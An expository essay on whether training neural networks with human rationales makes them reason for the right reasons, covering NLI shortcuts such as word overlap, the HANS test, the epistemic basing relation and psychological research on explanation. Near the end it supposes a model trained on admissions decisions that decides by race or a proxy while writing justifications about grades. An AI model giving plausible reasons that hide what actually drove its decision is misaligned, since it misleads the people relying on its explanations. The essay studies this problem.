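# Can supervision with human reasoning teach neural networks to solve tasks for the right reasons?

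## What does it mean for a network to solve a task for the right reasons?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable weights. In supervised learning, engineers give the program examples with known answers, or labels, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. Because training checks only for this match, a network can reach correct answers through a pattern that happens to hold in its training examples but that no person would offer as a reason. One proposed remedy is to train on human reasons as well as answers, an idea that appeals partly because people learn from explanations. A rationale is a human account of why an input has its label. It can be a set of highlighted words or image regions (a highlight rationale) or ordinary sentences (a free-text rationale). Any training that uses rationales in addition to labels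 is called rationale supervision. To judge whether it works, we need to know what "right reasons" means for a network and what evidence could settle the question.

### Word overlap in natural language inference

Much of the research uses a task called natural language inference (NLI). A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. A fluent reader can tell from who paid whom. A program that answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise would get the first pair right but the second wrong, because both premises contain all the words of the hypothesis.

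Such a program would score better on the usual training data than its method justifies. The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) holds about 550,000 pairs. Crowd workers read an image caption, which served as the premise, and wrote a hypothesis for each of the three labels, so each label covers about a third of the pairs. In *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019) ranked the pairs by how many words the two sentences share. Entailments made up 33.4% of all pairs, 39.5% of the 10,000 with the most overlap and 50.8% of the top 1,000. In the top 1,000, contradictions fell from 33.3% to 8.5% and neutral pairs rose to 40.7%, so heavy overlap is stronger evidence against contradiction than for entailment. This is probably because a worker who needs a contradiction can describe a different scene, while a worker who needs an entailment can trim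 the caption. The effect also shows up in which pairs are hard for models. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) found that for BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, entailments with no shared words were the hardest in SNLI and contradictions with no shared words were the easiest.

Word overlap in SNLI is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but isn't part of the task. A decision rule that relies on such links is a shortcut. Dasgupta and colleagues found that InferSent, a recurrent network that scored 84.8% on SNLI's test set, used a shortcut of this kind. They gave it pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order, such as "the woman is more cheerful than the man" and "the man is more cheerful than the woman". It labelled nearly all of the pairs entailment, though half were contradictions.

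The best-known test of this kind is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). It targets three shortcuts. The first is to rely on word overlap. The second is to assume that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The third is to assume that a premise entails any complete phrase inside it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". They generated 30,000 pairs from thirty sentence templates. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. They trained four models on MNLI, a sister dataset to SNLI with text from several genres, and tested them on HANS. In MNLI, 2,158 pairs fit the overlap shortcut and only 261 go against it.

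BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% when the correct answer was entailment. When the correct answer was non-entailment, it scored 16% on the overlap pairs, 4% on the word-run pairs and 16% on the phrase pairs, where chance is 50%. It scored 0% on simple swaps of subject and object. HANS is somewhat hard for people too, with crowd workers averaging 76% and linguists 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), whereas someone relying on the shortcuts would do well only on the entailment half.

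BERT had the capacity to do better. When McCoy and colleagues retrained it with 30,000 extra pairs on the HANS pattern, it scored 100% in every category. The original labels had not ruled out the shortcut. Retraining could also introduce a new shortcut. When the extra pairs included passives that do not entail the hypothesis but none that do, BERT got every entailing passive wrong, perhaps because it now treated any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. BERT is small and old by present standards, so these results illustrate the problem clearly but do not show how current language models perform.

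### Which correlations are spurious?

Word overlap is easy to call spurious after seeing HANS, but a general criterion is harder to find. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a strict one, that no single feature in a language-understanding task should carry any information about the label. Film reviews that contain "amazing" are mostly favourable, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. By this criterion, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even one that helps to sort reviews, and anyone testing whether a machine understands reviews has to remove it.

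Formally, if y is the label and xᵢ the presence of word i, then p(y | xᵢ) should be the same for every label, which means one half with two labels and one third with SNLI's three. Real datasets depart from this because people write and select the examples. Gardner and colleagues model the bias, in the two-label case, as a person who draws examples from an unbiased pool and discards each negative example containing "amazing" with probability r. The share of positive labels among the remaining "amazing" examples is then 1/(2 − r), which is one half when r is zero and two thirds when r is one half. Collecting more data in the same way leaves this share unchanged and only makes the bias easier to detect.

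To find the offending words they use a standard test of proportions:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

In this formula, n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that carry a given label, and p₀ is the share expected in an unbiased dataset. If a word occurs 1,600 times in SNLI and 640 of those pairs, or 40%, are entailments, then with p₀ at one third, z is about 5.7. The same 40% among 100 occurrences gives a z of about 1.4, which chance could easily produce. The statistic therefore catches frequent words that slightly favor one label, as well as extreme cases such as "Nobody". *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) lists 52 occurrences of that word in SNLI, all labeled contradiction. Gardner and colleagues used a strict threshold that allowed for the 28,000 words in the vocabulary, and still found a very large number of words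 that exceeded it.

These slight correlations between words and labels do affect models. Gardner and colleagues fed an SNLI-trained network inputs of one word each. Compared with low-z words, words with a high z for a label raised the network's probability for that label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. They concede that one-word inputs are strange, and a network may treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

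Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, objected that the criterion treats two different kinds of feature as the same. The name "Spielberg" in a film review is irrelevant, because replacing it doesn't change the verdict. But the word "not" in "The differential will not grow" can be essential. If the premise describes the differential compounding to a hefty sum, "not" makes the pair a contradiction, and nobody could label the pair correctly without it. To distinguish the two kinds, they used two quantities from the theory of causation. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different, and its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. "Spielberg" is low on both, while "not" is high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Word overlap is like "not"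 in this respect, since changing "The actor paid the doctor" to "The teacher paid the doctor" will usually make an entailment no longer hold. Even an ideal reader depends on such features, and makes mistakes only by depending on them alone.

This corrects how people use Gardner's criterion, but it departs less from the criterion's spirit than it may seem, because Gardner and colleagues also held that meaning lies in "complex feature interactions", which are effects on the output that depend on several input features together and not on each alone. For example, working out who paid whom takes the verb, the "was", the "by" and the order of the nouns. But a model can combine features and still reason badly. Word overlap is itself an interaction, since it depends on comparing two sentences. McCoy and colleagues point out another. Of the 261 MNLI pairs that go against the overlap shortcut, 133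 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model could fit them by learning that this arrangement means contradiction. That rule uses both sentences and is still wrong, since "The man who did not eat slept" entails "The man slept". We therefore need to distinguish spurious interactions from the ones that belong to the task.

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) asked whether training on human rationales lets models "rely on human-aligned reasoning rather than spurious feature interactions". They applied the z-statistic to SNLI and found that high word overlap, meaning that at least 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise, had a z of 140 for entailment, higher than any single word. For contradiction, "sleeping" had a z of 81 and "cat" had 51. A network trained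 only on labels will learn these associations, whereas human rationales also carry information about how people reach the answer. The researchers hoped that training on rationales might make models more robust, more trustworthy or more cognitively plausible, meaning more like people in behaviour, representations or processing. Their results varied with the model, the task and the amount of data.

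### Four readings of "right reasons"

"Human-aligned reasoning" can mean at least four things, and a network can meet one standard while failing another.

People who collect highlight rationales usually take "the right reasons" to mean the right evidence, so the output should depend on the parts of the input that a person would cite. This requirement is weaker than it looks, because a model that counts matching words depends on "actor", "paid" and "judge", which are very likely the words a person would highlight, and still gets the swapped pair wrong.

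HANS instead tests whether a network has learned the right input-output rule, meaning that its answers agree with a competent speaker's on all possible inputs, including rare constructions. This is enough for many practical purposes, but it doesn't determine how the network reaches its answers. A pupil who has memorized the multiplication table and one who adds repeatedly will give the same answers to every question in the table. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) observed that researchers often assume two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. They listed this assumption without judging its merits.

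A network's process is the series of steps it takes between the input and the answer. For the judge and the actor, the right steps might be recognising the passive, working out who pays, and comparing the result with the hypothesis. Requiring the right process has become more pressing with language models that write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before an answer, because the trace looks like a record of the process but may not be one.

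The right motive matters when the output is a decision about how to act. A chatbot may decline to help with a fraud because of the harm to the victim, or because such refusals earned high scores in training. The request and the refusal are identical in the two cases, and the difference would appear only where avoiding harm and scoring well call for different responses. Philosophers of action draw a related distinction between explanatory reasons, which account for what someone did, and motivating reasons, which are the person's own reasons for doing it. *Epistemic Reasons II* applies this distinction to belief with the case of Jessie, whose brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion is a reason why she has them, but she has no reasons of her own for them. A network may not have motives in any rich sense, but in a thin sense its motive is the consideration that, if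 it changed, would change the network's behaviour.

### Having a reason and answering because of it

Process and motive share a difficulty familiar to epistemologists. Suppose a network labels the judge-and-actor pair correctly and outputs the explanation that the passive makes the actor the one who pays. That is a good reason for the answer, but the network may not have produced the answer for that reason.

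The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines the basing relation as the one that holds between a reason and a belief when the person holds the belief for that reason. According to Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, a belief is merely justifiable if the person has sufficient reasons for it but hasn't appropriately connected it to them. It becomes justified only when the person holds it on the basis of those reasons.

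Keith Lehrer's example of a superstitious lawyer shows that someone can have a good argument for a belief without holding the belief because of it. Everyone thinks the lawyer's client committed eight murders. The lawyer, who trusts the cards completely, reads them and becomes convinced that the client is innocent of the eighth. Later the lawyer finds a complicated argument that proves the same thing and sees that it is correct, but the case is so horrible that only the cards, and never the argument alone, could produce the belief. Lehrer thought that the lawyer could still have knowledge through the argument. Alvin Goldman found that unconvincing, because the cards alone fix the belief. A network that outputs a sound rationale beside an answer it reached by a shortcut is in much the same position as the lawyer. Worrying about shortcuts makes sense only if one sides with Goldman.

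Most accounts of what it means to base a belief on a reason say that the reason must cause the belief. An example from Alvin Plantinga shows that causation is not enough. A man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg, and so comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief but is not evidence for it. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) summarizes a different, dispositional account, in which a belief is based on a reason if the person would tend to revise or drop the belief on losing that reason. This account suggests an experiment in which we remove the reason and see what happens to the answer.

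*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the basing relation to language models. In one experiment, a model chose settings meant to make programs run faster and explained each choice. The choices improved performance 72% of the time, but the stated hypothesis matched the measured changes only 41% of the time. In one case, the model predicted a gain from fewer cache misses (failed look-ups in fast memory), and the program ran slightly faster, but the miss rate did not change. In a second experiment, on tuning the training of neural networks, the explanations succeeded more often (90%) than the actions (60%). The paper concludes that such outputs lack proper basing, but the figures show only that the explanations were often false of the hardware. A mistaken theory can still be the one that led to the choice, as it often is with people.

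An explanation of a model's output is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing or if it matches their own explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the two must be kept separate, because a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful account of why a program rated a defendant likely to reoffend may be worse off than one who reads nothing. They add that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Training a network to write the rationales people write pushes it towards plausible text, but the training objective does not require that text to report what caused the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) raises the same concern about large language models' explanations of their own outputs, and notes that researchers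 have no agreed measure of how faithful these explanations are.

### Challenge data, attribution and intervention

Researchers have three main ways of finding out which reasons a network uses.

Challenge data, such as HANS, are test cases on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. Their weakness is that they are usually out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ systematically from the training data. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, on two sets of non-entailment pairs with heavy word overlap. It scored 56.2% on pairs from HANS and 93.6% on pairs from MNLI itself. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so a low score may reflect unfamiliar grammar as much as reliance on overlap. Results also vary between challenge sets. Ross and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.27 between the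 effect of rationale training on HANS and its effect on another set, in which people had edited sentences to change the label. A good score is evidence about the network's rule, but only for the shortcuts that somebody thought to test, and it provides little evidence about process.

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a single output, often as a heat map over words or image regions, which researchers then compare with human highlights. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) point out in *VISFIS* that a match with human highlights is evidence of human-like reasoning only if the map is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point to a deeper problem, which is that heat maps rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, and this is false when features interact. No division of credit among "actor", "judge" and "by" can express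 the rule that combines them. Ying and colleagues also scored models that answer questions about pictures (visual question answering) on several "right for the right reason" metrics, such as whether a model still answers correctly when it sees only the regions that people marked. None of the metrics predicted out-of-distribution accuracy better than ordinary test accuracy did.

The closest test of the basing relation is intervention, in which the experimenter changes the supposed reason and checks whether the answer changes. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open language models to answer a question by choosing among several candidates with short profiles, then to name a candidate they had rejected and say what its profile lacked. One model rejected a film because the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi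 added a sentence giving a date of death, the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. When the added sentence was instead an irrelevant one about Chilean football, the model did not change its answer.

Across many items, the results were mixed. With three models and four candidates, supplying the missing fact affected the choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. The effect was not significant with three other models, or with six candidates. The firmest result was that, in the six-candidate runs, the same irrelevant sentence affected the choice more when Rastogi put it in the rejected candidate's profile than in the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. Without the irrelevant sentence as a comparison, some of the effect of adding any text to a profile would have been mistaken for an effect of the reason.

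Researchers can edit a model's rationale as well as its input. Agarwal and colleagues describe experiments that cut a model's reasoning short or insert mistakes into it. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably reached it without relying on that text. But an unchanged answer is ambiguous when the network has more than one way to produce it. For example, a network may compute who paid whom and also count matching words, and removing either process leaves the other to produce the same answer. Edits can also change the output just by making the text odd.

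All three tests apply to a finished network, but rationale supervision also raises a question about how training produced that network. Suppose that a model trained with rationales does better on HANS than one trained on labels alone. The human reasons may have taught it something, or the extra training target may have kept it from fitting the labels too closely, which any text or highlights might have done. In the second case, as in Plantinga's teacup example, the rationales would cause the improvement, but not through their content. According to Ying and colleagues, Shrestha and colleagues found that the gains from supervising visual question-answering models with human highlights persisted when the highlights were random.

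Experiments therefore need a wrong-rationale control, a model trained on random, shuffled or corrupted rationales in the same format and quantity. Ross and colleagues shuffled their rationales so that each was paired with the wrong input. Ying and colleagues used random highlights and found that their method's improvement disappeared, which is good evidence that it had drawn on the human annotations. Experiments still need the label-only model, since a model trained on genuine rationales may beat one trained on shuffled rationales only because the shuffling made the second model worse.

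## Why might human explanations make a network reason more like a person?

A wrong-rationale control can show whether the content of human reasons matters to a network, but the grounds for expecting it to matter come mostly from psychology. In *Reasoning with Natural Language Explanations*, Valentino and Freitas (2024) call the ability to explain "an archetypal feature of human rationality" and present explanation as a possible remedy for shortcuts. They also warn that current methods are "still poorly informed by theories and accounts of explanations", which is a reason to check how far psychology supports the hope that explanations will help.

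The hope that human explanations will make a network reason more like a person rests on some mix of four claims: people learn well from explanations, language conveys concepts that examples rarely reveal, the reasons people give tend to be causes, and a model that makes mistakes like people's is easier to predict and trust. Even if all four are true, they support different conclusions, because a network can resemble people in several ways.

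Beinborn and Hollenstein (2024) divide cognitive plausibility into behavioural patterns, representational structure and procedural strategies. A network resembles people in behaviour if it gives the same answers, including the wrong ones, and has difficulty with the same items. It resembles them in representation if its internal states group things as people do, for instance by placing "The judge was paid by the actor" closer to "The actor paid the judge" than to "The actor was paid by the judge", even though the first and last sentences contain the same words. It resembles them in process if it takes similar steps from the sentences to the answer. Beinborn and Hollenstein could not identify one approach that improves all three. Matusevych (2024), in a review of their book *Cognitive Plausibility in Natural Language Processing*, notes that the field has only slowly begun to evaluate anything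 besides accuracy.

A network can resemble people and still be wrong. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy on HANS, so a network that copied their behaviour perfectly would get about a quarter of the pairs wrong.

### Learning by explaining

The most common argument starts from human learning. People who learn with explanations understand more and generalise further than people who see only examples. If the information in the explanations produces this benefit, then a network that receives the same information should also benefit, and should come to solve the task somewhat as people do. There is good experimental evidence that explanations help people learn, but much of it concerns people who worked out the explanations for themselves rather than being given them.

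An early demonstration comes from *Schema Acquisition from One Example* (Ahn, Mooney and colleagues, 1987), in which participants read a story about four friends who each want something that costs about $240 but have only $60 to spare every third month. Every third month, each friend pays in $60 and one of them takes the whole sum, in an order decided by drawing lots. The experimenters discarded data from anyone who had already heard of this kind of savings club, which exists in Korea and India. Eleven students who read this story and two others wrote a general description of the method in each. On average, they stated 84% of the conditions required for the plans to work, such as equal contributions and as many meetings as members. They also recognised 88% of the details that could vary, such as what the friends bought and where.

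Readers can do this because they can see why each step is there. They keep the lots, which make the order fair, and drop the brand of the car stereo, which plays no part in the plan. Ahn and colleagues took the idea from GENESIS, a computer program that built an explanation of how a character's actions achieved a goal and then deleted every detail the explanation didn't need. GENESIS was not a neural network, and it relied on prior knowledge of goals and plans.

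In a second experiment, eight students read the stories and seven others read abstract descriptions of the same plans. All of them then wrote new stories that used the plans. Those who had seen only an example respected 90% of the conditions, and those who had read the general description respected 87%. The groups were tiny, but the result is hard to use as support for rationale supervision, because readers who could construct the explanation themselves gained nothing from being given it.

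*Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) tested the effect of prompting people to explain what they read. Fourteen eighth-grade pupils read a 101-sentence passage on the circulatory system and explained each sentence aloud, while ten others read the passage twice without any prompt. The pupils who explained gained 32% from a test before the reading to a test after it, and the others gained 22%. On the hardest questions, whose answers the passage never stated, the gains were 22.6% and 12.5%. One pupil read that the septum divides the heart and that the two sides pump blood to different places, and concluded, though the passage had not said so, that the septum is like a wall that keeps the blood from mixing.

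The two groups differed in more than the prompts to explain. Chi and colleagues had meant them to spend about the same time on the passage, but the prompted pupils took 2 hours 5 minutes on average and the others 1 hour 6 minutes. The prompted pupils also answered direct questions about what the parts of the system are for. Another finding is harder to explain by extra time. The four pupils who explained most produced 87 explanations each on average, only 61 of them correct, and still tended to gain more than four others who averaged 29. Since nearly a third of their explanations were wrong, the benefit probably came much more from connecting each sentence of the passage to what they already knew than from having correct statements to learn.

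Chi and colleagues also cite a review by Webb of 19 studies in which pupils learned mathematics or computing in small groups. Pupils who gave elaborate explanations tended to achieve more, but receiving elaborate explanations had few significant benefits. This is a correlation, and abler pupils may simply explain more. Still, a network in rationale supervision is like the pupils who received explanations, since people wrote the rationales. Even in self-rationalization, where one model learns to output both an answer and a free-text rationale, the model is more like a pupil learning to recite someone else's explanation.

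Williams and Lombrozo, in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (2010), proposed that explaining leads people to interpret what they are learning as an instance of a unifying pattern. If so, explaining should hurt learning when the pattern has exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested this on 240 people in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013).

The participants learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories. Each vehicle had its own colour, so participants could succeed by memorising the colours. Each also had a feature that suggested a cold or a warm climate, such as driving on glaciers or in jungles, and climate predicted the category for either all ten vehicles or only eight. After each guess, participants were told the correct category. Half then explained aloud why the vehicle might belong to it, and the other half said whatever they were thinking.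 When climate predicted the category of every vehicle, the explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference was not significant. When there were two exceptions, 52% of the explainers failed to sort all ten vehicles correctly within fifteen rounds, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers had learned the climate features better and the colours worse. In a second experiment, participants learned to predict which of ten people give to charity, and the explainers still made more mistakes on the exceptions in the fifth and last round of practice.

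BERT failed in a similar way in the previous section, where it followed word overlap despite the few pairs that contradicted it. Making a network more like a person who explains could therefore strengthen its reliance on a broad pattern that is wrong. But a broad pattern can also help with new cases, whereas someone who has memorised that the red vehicle is a Dax has no way to classify an eleventh vehicle in a new colour. Williams and colleagues also point out that ignoring exceptions can help when observations are noisy. The benefit depends on whether the pattern is the right one, and people can judge that using more than the examples. Williams and Lombrozo (2013) found evidence that explaining leads people to use prior knowledge when deciding how widely a pattern applies. A learner without that knowledge would favour broad patterns but have no means of choosing between them.

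### Concepts that examples do not name

Explanations may also help because language contains relational concepts, which apply to a thing only because of how it stands to other things. A green block is the odd one out only if the blocks around it are another colour, and the actor is the payer only because of the transaction with the judge. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) draw on the psychologist Dedre Gentner, who holds that such concepts are "culturally and linguistically shaped" and not simply supplied by the natural world. They suggest that the absence of explanations may partly account for neural networks' weakness at relational reasoning. Their simulated agents learned relational tasks better when they also had to predict explanations.

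For rationale supervision, the argument would be that a written reason can name the relation between two sentences that makes "entailment" correct, whereas a label gives only the answer. A network that learns to produce the reason has to represent that relation in its internal states, and can then use it to answer. If this holds, the network's representations will become more like ours, whether or not its reasoning process does.

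This depends largely on whether the human text names the relation, and Tan (2021) shows in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* that it often does not. In e-SNLI, which adds crowd workers' explanations to SNLI, one premise describes men in green hats who appear to be attending a gay pride festival. The hypothesis is that men are attending a festival, and the explanation reads "The men are attending the festival." The missing step, that a gay pride festival is a kind of festival, was presumably too obvious to write down. A network could learn to produce explanations like this by copying the hypothesis, without representing any relation.

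Tan argues that people never lay out a full deduction, so everyday explanations leave out whatever the speaker and listener both already know. Even Tan's own example of a good explanation has gaps. Tan justifies the claim that 1997 was the year an album was released by pointing out that "It" refers to the album and that "on July 1, 1997" modifies "released", but doesn't mention that 1997 is a year. Human readers don't need to be told this, but a network that starts with no knowledge of the world might, and annotators have no particular reason to include it.

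The argument also works only for explanations that show how the evidence leads to the label. Tan calls these proximal mechanisms and distinguishes them from evidence, the marked words or sentences, which doesn't show how it bears on the answer. For example, highlighting "actor", "paid" and "judge" doesn't show who paid. Highlights can be incomplete even as evidence. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) includes a case where the annotator didn't highlight the album's title and another where the annotator marked one insult in a comment but missed the next. Some labels also leave annotators little to mark. The highlights in e-SNLI cover close to 40% of the words for entailment but only 16% for neutral pairs, probably because a pair is neutral when the premise lacks something.

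Tan's remaining category is the procedure, a rule that one can follow step by step. To decide whether a text describes two people as married, one annotator suggested checking whether the words "and his wife" appear between their names. A network trained to follow this rationale would learn a shortcut that a person wrote. The rule works for "Tom Brady and his wife Gisele Bündchen", but it would also label Tom Brady and Ann Jones as married in "Tom Brady and his wife had dinner with Ann Jones".

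### Do people's reasons track causes?

Lombrozo and Vasilyeva observe in *Causal Explanation* that explanations often appeal to causes. According to work by Lombrozo and Carey that Lampinen and colleagues cite, people also prefer to emphasise causes that will help them predict and change things in future. Children accept many kinds of explanation, while adults favour causes that generalise, so this preference may be partly learned.

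Causes tend to hold when circumstances change, but spurious correlations often don't. In SNLI, the word "sleeping" is a sign of contradiction, but nobody would give that as a reason. Given a premise about a man running and a hypothesis that he is sleeping, people would say that nobody can run and sleep at the same time, which is true in any dataset. A network that relied on their reason should therefore keep giving correct answers on text from elsewhere. By this argument, the network should behave like a person in new conditions, but it need not have human-like representations or go through human-like steps. The argument is also stronger for written reasons than for highlights, because anyone who highlights the evidence for this pair will mark "sleeping", the word that carries the spurious correlation.

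The weak point is the assumption that people know what caused their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gathered evidence that they often do not. In their best-known experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when they asked about position directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

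Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly have caused their response, not by looking inward. Another of their experiments, in which 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, supports this more directly. In the passage, a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. For some of the students, they removed a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, yet 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the effect. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same pattern. They could not remember being moved by the description, so they must have been guessing from a general idea of what moves readers. The students who had read it may well have been doing the same.

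The evidence has limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. People might also identify their reasons more accurately if they were trained in introspection or questioned while making a judgement. The preference for items on the right may not be general either, since *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several studies in which people preferred items in the middle. But the objection requires only that people sometimes sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with their choice, and the stocking results are hard to interpret any other way.

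How much this damages rationale supervision depends on whether a rationale is meant to justify a label or to record how the annotator reached it. Annotators who explain why a premise entails a hypothesis are describing the sentences, and their explanation can be correct even if they reached the label by a hunch. Tan also distinguishes applying shared guidelines, as in judging entailment, from reporting one's own mental processes. For tasks with a public standard of correctness, Nisbett and Wilson's results leave the argument from causes mostly intact. They are a much bigger problem for the idea that a network trained on rationales will learn to think as the annotators did, because the rationales may not record how the annotators thought.

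The damage is worse when the label is itself a personal judgement. Suppose we trained a network on the shoppers' choices and the reasons they gave. Because the stockings were identical, only position could help it predict the choices, but it would learn to give the shoppers' reasons instead. Tan mentions research on admissions decisions in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences based on race. A network trained on such decisions and their justifications could fit both by relying on race, or a proxy for it, while writing about grades. Its decisions and explanations would quite closely resemble those of the people it learned from, but it would be deciding for the wrong reasons.

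People also explain fluently when they are mistaken. Tan points out that annotators supply explanations for incorrect labels and for tasks they do badly, so a rationale doesn't show that its author understood the case. Explaining is a different ability from predicting, and usually a harder one. Most of us can predict that a car will start when we turn the key, but few of us could explain in any detail why it does.

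The reasons people give also depend on the question they are asked. Tan compares two projects that collected highlights for film reviews. One asked for the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, and the other asked for all the words that reflect the sentiment. A review often contains both praise and complaint, and its label depends on which outweighs the other. Annotators usually mark only the words that support the label, so the weighing, which is most of the reasoning, is missing from the data. Such highlights are answers to one particular question about the label, so they should not be treated as the human reasons for it.

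### Errors that people can anticipate

Ross and colleagues hoped that one benefit would be trustworthiness. People have long experience of other people's mistakes and know roughly where to check for them. But a user who had seen BERT do well on ordinary sentence pairs would hardly have guessed that it failed on every simple swap of subject and object in HANS. If training on human reasons made a model's mistakes more like ours, users could better tell when to rely on it, even if it were no more accurate. This benefit depends only on the model's behaviour, so its internal workings could be entirely unlike ours, provided that it went wrong where people do.

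The argument assumes that people are good at predicting human error, and Nisbett and Wilson give some reason to doubt it. Predicting someone's next mistake is harder than knowing the general type of mistake people make. Nisbett and Wilson designed their experiments so that subjects would misreport what influenced them, expecting some influences to work unnoticed and others to have no effect. Most of the influences they expected to work had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect had one. By their own account, they predicted the effects no better than their subjects reported them.

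A drawback of shared errors is that people checking a model's work are least likely to notice the mistakes they would have made themselves. Training on written rationales also acts most directly on the model's explanations, so the model could come to sound human before its errors became any more human. Users would then trust it more without being better able to predict what it does.

For some tasks, nobody wants a model to make human-like errors anyway. Tan distinguishes emulation, in which people supply the labels and the model learns to match them, from discovery, in which the labels come from outcomes in the world, such as the effect of a medical treatment or the popularity of a tweet. In discovery tasks, a model may find patterns that people have missed. Lampinen and colleagues make a similar point about predicting protein structure, where deep learning is promising partly because people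 do not understand the domain well. That lack of understanding also makes the domain hard for people to explain.

### Concepts, gradients and pretrained models

A further difficulty for all four arguments is that a network does not take in an explanation the way a person does. Someone who hears "the actor is the one who pays, because 'by' comes before 'the actor'" already knows what paying is and what it means for one thing to be true because of another. They can connect the new fact to these concepts and apply it to the next sentence they read, perhaps one with a different verb.

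Suppose that a network trains on the same words through self-rationalization, writing its answer first. If x is the input, y the label and e₁, e₂, … the successive words of the human explanation, training reduces a quantity of this kind:

L = −log p(y | x) − λ Σₜ log p(eₜ | x, y, e₁, …, eₜ₋₁)

The first term is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability, and the second is small when it gives each word of the explanation a high probability. The number λ sets how much the explanation counts. The training algorithm computes the gradient of L, the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase L fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The formula treats the explanation as a series of words to predict, so "the" counts in the same way as "because". It also doesn't require the computation that produces the explanation to play any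 part in producing the answer. The two tasks share weights, so learning one may change how the network does the other, but it need not. Similarly, training on highlights may push the network to give more weight to certain words without indicating what it should do with them.

In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) state formally that explanations can directly favour some settings of the weights over others only if an interpretation function, either learned or designed by people, translates a set of explanations into a preference among settings. Human listeners already have their own way of interpreting explanations. Hase and Bansal also reviewed studies that trained models to output free-text explanations, and none reported better performance on the task itself. They found it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to write coherent explanations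 without this affecting its task performance.

Explanations helped the agents trained by Lampinen and colleagues, who acknowledge that people can learn from a single explanation because they already know the language. Their agents, by contrast, had to learn the language and the task together, from many repetitions of similar explanations.

This describes networks that start from nothing, but language models have learned from enormous amounts of text before anyone trains them on rationales. They may already have concepts of paying, causing and contradicting that an explanation could draw on. That answers the objection that human explanations leave too much unsaid, because a model that already knows a gay pride festival is a festival doesn't need to be told. It also means explanations can be used in a way much closer to how people use them. A person can put an explanation in the model's prompt,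 and the model can apply it at once without any change to its weights, although the effect lasts only as long as the explanation stays in the prompt.

But the same knowledge makes the explanation less necessary. Hase and Bansal point out that, for some tasks, people may be unable to tell a model anything it doesn't already know or couldn't infer. This fits the psychological account that Williams and colleagues give, in which a prompt to explain should do little for learners who can find the pattern without it or who know too little to think of plausible patterns. Explanations should help most between these extremes. Pretraining gives a model enough knowledge to benefit from explanations, but on many tasks it may give the model so much that explanations add little.

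Explanations could still help by showing a network which of the features already available to it should determine its answer. Pretrained BERT could master HANS once it had seen suitable examples, but the MNLI labels had allowed it to rely on word overlap instead of syntax. A human explanation could specify which of the two to use, even if it taught the model nothing new. This role is more modest than the comparison with a pupil suggests, but also more plausible.

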